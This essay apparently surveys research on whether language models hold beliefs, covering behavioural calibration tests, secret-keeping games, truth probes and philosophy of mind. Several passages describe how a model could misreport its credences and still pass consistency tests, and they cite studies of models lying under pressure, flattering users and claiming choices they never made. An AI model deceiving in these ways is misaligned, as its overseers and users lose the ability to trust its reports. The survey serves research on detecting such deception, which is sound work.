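Passing both conditions means only that the data didn't refute the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the model believes them, and that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

A deceiver could simply state half its real credence in heart disease, and diagnose the disease when its real credence is above 0.5. Each stated number corresponds to exactly one credence, so the decision adds no information beyond that number. Diagnoses also become more common as the stated number rises. Since the model diagnoses the disease whenever it states more than 0.25, an observer would conclude that it considers a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm, when it actually considers them equally bad. The halved probabilities also pass the coherence test about patients' ages, because halving every term in an average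 halves the average. Comparing them with actual outcomes would show that they are too low, but an honest model that underestimated the risk and considered missed cases worse than false alarms would produce the same data.

Some experiments test for misreporting by varying the incentive to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats a model's answer as its belief if nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive and its answers to related questions agree. A statement under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. In a similar test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), about 83% of the models gave dishonest answers under pressure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% for accuracy but only 69% for honesty. These tests can't detect a model that misreports in the same way with and without pressure, as the halving model does.

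Training a model to be honest is difficult for a related reason. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the agent itself considers most probable. Developers can't observe an agent's beliefs, so they reward answers that they judge to be correct. Suppose an engineer trains a model to find faulty code and labels every training example correctly. The model may learn to report whether the code is faulty, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies earn the same reward until the model is given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

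Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may produce one that imitates the evaluator. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is. A medical model trained on doctors' assessments might learn to state the probability a doctor would give. If its diagnoses still relied on a better estimate of its own, they would carry information about the disease beyond the stated probability, and the sufficiency test could detect it. If its diagnoses imitated the doctors too, the model could pass the test.

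## Whether one inferred belief predicts many of a model's answers

A mismatch between a model's stated probability and its decision can't show whether the model has no stable belief or just reports one badly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder therefore treat belief as a hidden number that an observer infers from many answers. If a model acts on a belief about whether a patient has kidney disease, a number inferred from some of its answers about that patient should predict its other answers.

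### A hidden number

For each case, let z, a number between 0 and 1, stand for the model's degree of belief in some event, such as this patient having kidney disease. The observer can't see z, but has a rule for each question that gives the probability of each answer at any value of z. The rules treat the answers as independent once z is fixed, so z has to account for everything the answers about one patient have in common.

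For a yes-or-no decision, the rule is

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. α and β belong to the question and stay the same for every patient. Together they set a threshold, because the model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β. If α is 2.2 and β is 2, the threshold is at z = 0.25. The model then says yes about 80% of the time for a patient with a z of 0.4, and about 10% of the time for one with a z of 0.1. A larger β would make the switch sharper.

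When the question asks for a probability, the rule lets the reported number vary randomly, with z as its average. This ties z to the scale of probabilities. The observer then works in three steps:

1. Collect a model's answers to every question for a few hundred cases, and fit the rules to them.
2. Take a new case, look at only some of the answers, and calculate which values of z would make those answers likely.
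3. Use these values to predict the remaining answers.

The rules have to be simple, because complicated enough rules would let a single number encode any behaviour. Suppose a model gives 13 yes-or-no answers about a patient. An observer could write them as the digits of z, say 0.1011001110100, and adopt the rule that each digit gives the corresponding answer. This z would reproduce every answer, but a higher z wouldn't mean that the model was more confident of anything. Smolin and Wilder require the chance of a yes to rise with z, in line with Yamin and colleagues' monotonicity condition. If each answer changed from no to yes at a fixed value of z, then z could produce at most 14 of the 8,192 possible patterns of answers, so a good fit would be unlikely to occur by chance.

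They also tried more flexible rising curves, and two hidden numbers instead of one. Neither predicted noticeably better.

### Sixteen questions about each case

The experiment covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Kidney disease. The model reads a short profile of a real patient from a US health survey and decides, for example, whether to recommend screening.
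- Werewolf, a game in which the villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves. The model reads the transcript of a game between language models and decides whether to vote out a particular player.
- Social science. The model reads about two versions of a survey experiment and forecasts which produced the higher average answer. In one case, participants read about either a rising stock market or a mobile network's ratings, and then judged how blue-collar workers were doing.

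Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a decision without further instructions. The other 12 specified when to say yes, using three framings at four levels. At one of these levels, the three framings for kidney disease were:

| Framing | Instruction | Say yes if |
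|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | p ≥ 1/3 |
| Error costs | Missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient | 2p > 1 − p |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | 2p − (1 − p) > 0 |

The second and third conditions both simplify to p > 1/3, so an agent that maximises expected points should make the same choice in all three. A model shows a framing effect if its choices change with the framing while the payoffs stay the same. In general, a ratio of r to 1 corresponds to a threshold of 1/(r + 1). The other levels used ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

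### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder predicted the 13 decisions from the three likelihood questions, and then the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of patient pairs ranked in the right order, among pairs where the model gave the two patients different answers. Guessing would score 0.5. Capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Their chance of saying yes rose only loosely with z, whereas the strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed threshold.

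A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of question the observer has never seen the model answer. The observer fits the rules to two framings and predicts the third, or fits them to two domains and predicts the third, or does both at once. There is then no way to estimate a separate α and β for the new question, so the rule becomes

logit Pr(yes) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold that the instruction implies, and all the questions share the same α and β. For the most capable models, concordance was still close to 1, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models they were much less accurate than before.

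This is the best evidence in the experiment, because the observer predicts answers in new circumstances instead of summarising past ones. A z that only encoded past answers in its digits would not help the observer predict answers under a new framing.

For capable models, the stated probability predicts an answer almost as well as all the other answers do. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on the stated probability alone with predictions based on all the other answers, and calculated how much of the improvement over chance the stated probability recovered. For example, if the stated probability had a concordance of 0.87 and the other answers 0.90, where chance is 0.50, it would recover 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%. In the best models the figure was above 90%. Weak models' stated probabilities summarized their answers considerably less well.

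### Framing effects

A stated probability can contain the right information but be on the wrong scale. To check for this, Smolin and Wilder compared each fitted threshold with the one in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closest to the instructed ones, Qwen3 32B's were further off, and Gemma 3 4B's were furthest. The weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent screening decision. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

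Suppose a model screens patients whenever z is above 0.35 but accepts the equivalent bet only when z is above 0.65. For a patient with a z of 0.6, it will state a probability of about 60% and turn down a bet at 2 to 1. Turning down the bet is a mistake by the stated payoffs, though risk aversion could explain it. An observer who knows both thresholds can still predict the refusal, so a framing effect is compatible with a stable belief as long as the effect is also stable.

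Smolin and Wilder suggest that even less capable models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities. This is convincing for models of middling capability but less so for the weakest, whose answers z predicts poorly. Smolin and Wilder accept elsewhere in the paper that it may not be productive to describe early models in terms of belief.

### A narrow kind of question

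All 16 questions concerned one event with two possible outcomes, and most of them specified how the model's choice should depend on that event. They also included an instruction to reason before answering. A model could therefore write down a probability, compare it with the threshold and answer. That is a real use of a credence, but the prompt largely laid out how to use it. An agent that spends hours repairing software acts on many beliefs at once, and nobody tells it or the observer which of them matter. Smolin and Wilder leave such tasks to future work.

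The hidden number might also track something other than the event. A model that reacted to how ill a patient seemed overall would give related answers to all the questions about kidney disease, and z would predict them. Allowing a second hidden number can't rule this out, because all the questions were about kidney disease. An experimenter could ask the same models about a different illness in the same patients and check that the two inferred beliefs don't always rise and fall together.

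### Which entity holds the belief

Each question went to the model in a separate conversation, so an inferred belief z that predicts answers across questions describes something those conversations share. The obvious candidate is the model's fixed weights. But models generate reasoning partly at random, so a model may reach different conclusions in two conversations about the same patient.

Smolin and Wilder measured this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, then asked for a numerical probability five times after each, for a total of 750 answers per model and domain. On average, differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities for a given case.

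Half of the variation may still be a small amount. If the answers for one patient range from 0.10 to 0.14, the reasoning makes no difference to a decision with a threshold of one third. In a second experiment, which is more informative about behaviour, the models wrote 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and answered all 16 questions after each one. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers that followed another, but answers that followed the same piece were better predictors, sometimes much better.

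So some of what an observer attributes belongs to the model and some to a particular run of it. Philosophers have proposed several ways of drawing the line. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare these candidates:

| Candidate | What counts as one believer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, in every conversation | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
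| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | A conversation can move between servers, and one chip can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model running in one conversation | Its character can change partway through |
| Thread | A conversation, even if the service switches models | The new model replaces the old one's internal states |
| Instance-persona | A stretch of one conversation with a single persona | It begins with access to another believer's past |
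| Model-persona | Every stretch in which a model has the same persona | It can believe p in one conversation and not-p in another |

A persona here is a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs and values, such as the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. Chalmers favours the thread, while Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance and add the two persona views as serious rivals.

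Their argument against the thread uses an experiment in which Claude had to write a second line that rhymed with "grab it". Researchers found a representation of "rabbit" inside the model before it had written any of that line. If the service switched models after the words "His hunger", the new model would receive the text but not that representation, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

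The argument for attributing beliefs to personas is that doing so can improve predictions. A long conversation about a model's own experience can lead it from the assistant persona to one that claims to be conscious. An observer who still relied on beliefs inferred from the assistant's answers would then mispredict the model's answers. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took such a conversation with Qwen 3 32B and altered the stored traces of the persona in the model's earlier turns without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the alteration and a language model with it.

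If prediction is the standard, an observer may not need to assign every belief to the same believer. The observer can attribute to the model the belief that kidneys filter blood, because that belief holds in nearly every conversation, and attribute a credence about one patient to the instance that has just reasoned about that patient. The branching experiments didn't vary the persona, so they don't bear on the persona views. An experimenter could use the same method to test those views by inferring z from answers given in one persona and seeing how well it predicted answers in another.

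### Keeping a secret number

An instance of a model that had beliefs of its own should be able to choose something and stick to it. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and his co-authors argued that language models don't do this in twenty questions, the game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A model that agrees to think of an object doesn't commit to one, so every object that fits its answers so far remains possible.

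Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested the claim. They gave a model a list of ten numbers or ten things and told it to choose one secretly. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which item it had chosen, so that the question couldn't affect the game. The named item changed on these percentages of turns:

| Model | Numbers | Things |
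|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 23 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38 | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 12 |

In nearly every game the item changed at least once, although Luo and colleagues had turned off random sampling for these models. Even so, another model checked GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers and found no contradictions. Luo and colleagues describe the changes as drift in the model's internal belief. It seems more accurate to say that the model had no belief about a chosen item and produced an item whenever someone asked.

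*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that sees only the public conversation can't reliably host the game. Suppose the visible letters are L, A, blank, E. The model must accept the letter K if its secret word is "lake" and reject it if the word is "late". It receives the same input in both cases, so the input can't determine which reply is right. The argument assumes that the word could have been either one. A program that always chose "lake" could play without any memory, because it could work out its word again at each turn.

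That exception also explains how the same kind of system can keep a steady credence about a patient but fail to stick to an arbitrary choice it makes in secret. Each copy of the model can derive roughly the same credence from the patient's profile, which is in every prompt, but it can't derive an arbitrary choice from anything in the conversation.

Baldelli and colleagues tested this by copying conversations after four turns. One copy had to reveal the secret, and the others had to say whether it was a particular candidate. Models that saw only the public conversation were consistent in 2% to 26% of runs. When they could also see their own earlier private reasoning, they were consistent in 82% to 98% of Hangman runs, but in only 16% to 82% of runs where they played a patient with a secret illness. With just a short private note, rewritten at every turn, Qwen3 235B was consistent in 100% of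 Hangman runs. Whether an instance can hold such a belief therefore depends partly on what the software around the model stores.

### When outward behaviour matches

The problem persists in current products. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) describe five games of Bulls-and-Cows they played with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. The host of this game thinks of a five-digit number and scores each guess by how many digits are right. ChatGPT said in every game that it had chosen a number, but by the seventh turn at the latest, no number fitted all its answers. In one game, only 73685 fitted its first six answers, but when the experimenter guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that just two digits were in the right place.

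A better host could completely hide that it had no number. Before each reply, it would pick a random number consistent with its earlier answers, score the guess against it and forget it. Kocakir and Ugurdag show that games with this host have exactly the same distribution of outcomes as games with an honest one. In their simulations, both took 5.92 guesses on average. An observer who saw only finished games would have equal reason to attribute a secret number to either host.

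Copying the conversation would reveal the difference, because the forgetful host would name different numbers in different copies. The observer therefore needs to know the host's whole policy, not just how one game went. That policy indicates that the forgetful host knows which numbers its answers have ruled out but has no belief about which number is its own. Prediction gives the right answer here as long as it covers what would have happened in the other copies.

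It is less clear what to think about a system that passes in every copy. A program might add up points for a patient's age, blood pressure and diabetes, convert the total to a probability of kidney disease, and compare that probability with whatever threshold the question implies. One hidden number would predict its decisions perfectly in every framing, better than for any language model. An interpretationist can accept that the program has a very limited belief about the patient, much as McCarthy did for the thermostat. Someone who thinks belief requires a particular kind of internal state would want to know how the program, or the language model, arrives at its answers.

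## Whether belief requires the right internal state

A language model's answers don't show how it arrives at them, but researchers can examine its internal calculations. The model converts each word of a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in dozens of successive layers before it predicts the next word. A probe is a small, separate classifier that receives some of these activations but not the text. If it correctly classifies sentences as true or false, the model may have an internal representation of truth, which would be evidence of belief that doesn't depend on the model's answers.

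### How a probe works

A researcher can build a probe for truth in four steps:

1. Collect sentences whose truth is beyond doubt, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain".
2. Run each sentence through the model and record its activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations of the true sentences and subtract the average for the false ones. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
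4. Score new sentences by how far their activations lie along that direction.

Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations per word at each layer, but two are enough to show how a probe can go wrong. Suppose four sentences have these activations:

| Sentence | True? | Activations | Score, probe trained on the first two | Score, probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
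| Paris is in Spain | No | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe adds the first activation to twice the second. It classifies both of its training sentences correctly but misclassifies both sentences that contain "not". This is because the second activation tracks whether the two place names belong together, which coincides with truth only when there is no "not". The probe trained on all four sentences gives the second activation no weight.

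Early probes failed in a similar way. Azaria and Mitchell reported high accuracy in 2023, but their sentences contained no negations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein recall that when they added negations, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

Adding negated sentences to a probe's training data is easy, but separating truth from other properties that correlate with it is harder. The training sentences have to be settled facts, and nearly all settled facts are also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners. A probe could track either of those properties instead of truth and score just as well.

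### Why look inside

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that the methods economists use to find out what people believe will work on language models. An experimenter can offer a model a dollar if it rains but can't pay it, and it isn't clear that the model would care about money. They also write that models have no bodies and don't plan far ahead, so there is little behaviour to interpret. But a researcher can read and edit every activation, and can restart the model from exactly the same state.

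Part of this argument is out of date. Models now spend hours on software projects, and Smolin and Wilder could predict the stronger models' decisions even though the payoffs existed only in the prompt. Access to activations is also limited, because outside researchers have it only for models whose developers publish the weights.

A better reason to look inside a model is that some differences don't show in its behaviour. A model that always states half its real credence can pass Yamin and colleagues' tests, but its activations might contain the real one. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model interviewing job candidates, which could reject people because of their race and give a respectable reason each time.

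### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. Each is a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: what the probe reads from the representation is mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings roughly obey logic or the probability axioms, extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", and don't change when someone rewords a sentence.
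- Uniformity: the same method of reading works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way an agent relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

They require accuracy because a model's true beliefs are supposed to explain its success. They concede that Lewis's standard of reasonableness may be philosophically better, since a model trained entirely on careful lies would have false but reasonable beliefs. But truth is much easier to test than reasonableness.

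Coherence here means that internal states satisfy the rationality axioms. As with Dutch-book scores, an experimenter can check it without knowing the truth, so in 2022 Burns and colleagues could use a version of it to train a probe without labelling any sentence as true or false. But many properties other than belief are coherent, including truth in some imaginary world.

A probe can meet one condition and fail another. Azaria and Mitchell's was accurate on its own kind of sentence but incoherent, because it could give a sentence and its negation similar scores. A probe for the board game Othello shows use without uniformity, because it found a representation that the model used only for Othello. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Their probe could tell from the activations whether each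 square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that a powerful enough probe might recover the list of moves and compute the board itself. Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used the representation, by editing the activations to change the colour of a square. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

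Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs in general, because what a model does with a belief depends on what else it is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. A researcher would then shift its activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

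### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments usually evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always scores false sentences higher than true ones gets 0.

Whether a probe handles negation depends largely on which layer it reads. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts without negation were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, they scored about 0 on negated sentences, the same reversal as in the Paris example. In the middle layers, they handled both kinds of sentence.

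Probes also transfer well between models and formats. In *Social Priors* (2026), a single direction fitted on Qwen3-32B scored between 0.94 and 1.00 in 15 models without refitting. These scores slightly overstate how well the probe works. At a 1% false positive rate, it typically caught only half of the sentences it should have flagged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes trained on plain text scored 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B on sentences in a chat format. According to the same paper, such probes may track how likely or coherent a sentence sounds. This matters most for plausible falsehoods, such as claims that people in some past era believed.

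Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well a single truth direction generalizes. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction (such as who carried the One Ring) and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and did well on the other four. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model flattered a user. In these cases, the model first answered a science question, then switched to a different answer when the question was repeated with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred that answer.

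Ying and colleagues treat the switch as a lie because they assume the first answer was the model's belief. But an expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that conditionalized on it might sincerely change its mind. The low score could therefore mean that the probes miss some lies or that some of the switches weren't lies.

A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every one of them, so Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones. They then tested whether a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses these directions. They shifted its activations along each direction and measured the change in the ratio of the probability of a right answer to that of a wrong one, using 1,024 factual questions. Shifting along the narrow directions raised the ratio by about 5% on average, while shifting along the general direction lowered it by about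 7%. The general direction is accurate and uniform, but this experiment provides no evidence that the model uses it as a belief. The result is tentative because the effects were small and the general direction may mix truth with flattery.

A model might represent truth because doing so helps it predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions. This result makes it more credible that models represent truth, though a model trained on such text might also benefit from representing how reliable the text is.

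### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that behaves intelligently with no suitable process inside. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds the first stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass any hour-long conversational test, but Block thought that all the intelligence it showed was the programmers'. Copying the conversation, which exposed the forgetful host in Bulls-and-Cows, wouldn't expose this machine, because every copy would look up the same line.

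One reply is that nobody will ever meet such a machine. If a person could type any of 1,000 sentences at each of 20 turns, the table would need 10^60 entries, more than there are atoms in the Earth. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) therefore treats behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as what a mind consists of. If we find Jones holding a knife over a corpse, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't weaken that conclusion. This is a good answer for anyone judging real systems, but it doesn't help interpretationists, who say that well-explained behaviour is all there is to having beliefs.

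Lederman and Mahowald argue that interpretationists can deny that ELIZA, an early chatbot with canned responses, has beliefs, even if it fooled someone for an hour. Describing it as a lookup table would explain its behaviour better than attributing beliefs to it, because that description predicts its mistakes. This argument doesn't apply to Block's machine, which makes no mistakes during the hour. To predict its next line from the table, an observer would have to search all 10^60 entries, whereas attributing beliefs gives a quick and mostly correct prediction. By Lederman and Mahowald's criteria of accuracy, power and tractability, the machine seems to have beliefs until its hour is up. An interpretationist can accept this conclusion or add a requirement about how a system produces its behaviour.

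### Dispositions and representations

On Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, to believe something is to have most of the dispositions that we associate with believing it, so the account doesn't require a hidden state that is the belief. If Anna believes the room is too cold, she is disposed to put on a jumper, to feel surprised if a thermometer shows 25°C, and to conclude that the heating is off. These are dispositions to act, to have experiences and to think. A person can have some without the others, and Block's machine has only the dispositions to act.

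The account allows for cases in between. If a model gives a patient a 0.3 probability of heart disease and usually diagnoses the disease anyway, there may be no fact about what it "really" believes beyond what it would do in various circumstances. This seems a sensible description of many of the weaker models' results. However, if surprise has to be felt, nobody can say how closely a model fits the pattern without first deciding whether it feels anything.

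Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a system believes it is raining only if it has an internal state that represents rain and plays the right part in what the system does. On this view, Block's machine doesn't have that belief, because it only matches strings of text and has no state about rain that it could apply to a new question.

Even the program that adds up points to predict kidney disease meets this requirement. The probability it calculates is a suitable state, because the program uses it in roughly the way an agent uses a credence. But the program fails on uniformity, because it covers only one disease. Representationalism can therefore exclude Block's machine and still allow very simple believers.

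Lederman and Mahowald give two reasons to prefer interpretationism. People correctly attributed beliefs to one another long before they knew anything about brains, and an alien with quite different internals but similar behaviour could plausibly have beliefs too. A representationalist can agree with both points, as long as brains and aliens contain representations of some kind. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations. They defend uniformity in particular on practical grounds, because an observer can't do much with a representation that has to be found again for every topic.

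### Positions on language models

Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from the observation that it answers questions. They argue that something that reliably gives correct answers about geography knows some geography, and that it believes whatever it knows. Answering is also an action, and actions normally come with intentions and goals. They regard each step as a reasonable inference, not a definition. The weak point is how much the answers support these conclusions. Finding someone with a knife beside a corpse is much weaker evidence of murder if that person is an actor on a film set. Similarly, developers train language models to continue text written by people who have beliefs, so a model without beliefs is more likely to give sensible answers than an unfamiliar animal without beliefs would be.

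Lederman and Mahowald argue more cautiously that interpretationists already have a case for beliefs in language models. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will produce sentences such as "Lu reads French" and "Lu holds office hours." We can predict this far more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor than by calculating from its weights. The case would fail if the model gave wildly inconsistent answers about everything.

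Lederman and Mahowald also discuss a name that GPT-4 invented. Asked to rename a historical figure, it described a "Marion Starlight" who was plainly Robespierre. The name couldn't have inherited its reference to Robespierre from the training text, and on a standard theory, giving someone a new name requires an intention. They count this as some evidence for beliefs and intentions, but allow that the name might not refer to anyone.

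Murray Shanahan is more sceptical. In a 2022 passage that Herrmann and Levinstein quote, he writes that a "bare-bones" model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does "is sequence prediction". They reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet they track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. This reply works against an argument based only on the training goal. It is weaker against Shanahan's other objection, that small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see a model as pursuing one set of goals.

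Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent, or that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the variation. The second suggestion needs limits, because almost any answer could count as an attempt to please someone. Coding agents seem to have beliefs and goals, since they make plans and revise them when a test fails. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last.

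Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but that it remains open whether they act on those representations stably enough to have beliefs and desires. Of the experiments they cite, one by Shai and colleagues comes closest to finding credences. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained models on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The models' activations encoded the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far, in the arrangement that the theory of optimal prediction implied.

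### Whether probes need behavioural evidence

Cappelen and Dever argue that finding a representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. It isn't necessary because a speaker might produce sentences using rough shortcuts and consult the rules of grammar only now and then, to correct the shortcuts. She would be following the rules, but a brain scan taken while she spoke would show only the shortcuts. It isn't sufficient because a researcher has to interpret what the scan shows. If thinking about Aristotle activated neurons in the shape of Argentina, that wouldn't mean the thinker was representing Argentina.

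Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, add that current probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. For example, a nurse may treat a glove as contaminated while thinking it is probably clean. A state of acceptance can guide action, be fairly coherent and occur across many topics, so it could meet much the same conditions as belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, an observer has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what the system does.

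This argument is persuasive, and the use condition already relies partly on behaviour, because researchers test whether a model uses a representation by editing the representation and observing the output. But it doesn't follow that behaviour is enough by itself, since Block's machine and the model that halves its credences are problems for purely behavioural tests.

Smolin and Wilder's experiment comes close to the test that Friedman and Duede want, because one number per patient still predicted the stronger models' decisions when the stated stakes changed. That pattern fits a steady belief better than it fits acceptance. A researcher could run a probe on an open model during the same decisions. If the probe's reading changed with the patient's symptoms but not with the stakes, and editing the internal state it measured changed the decisions accordingly, the internal and behavioural evidence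 would support the same attribution.
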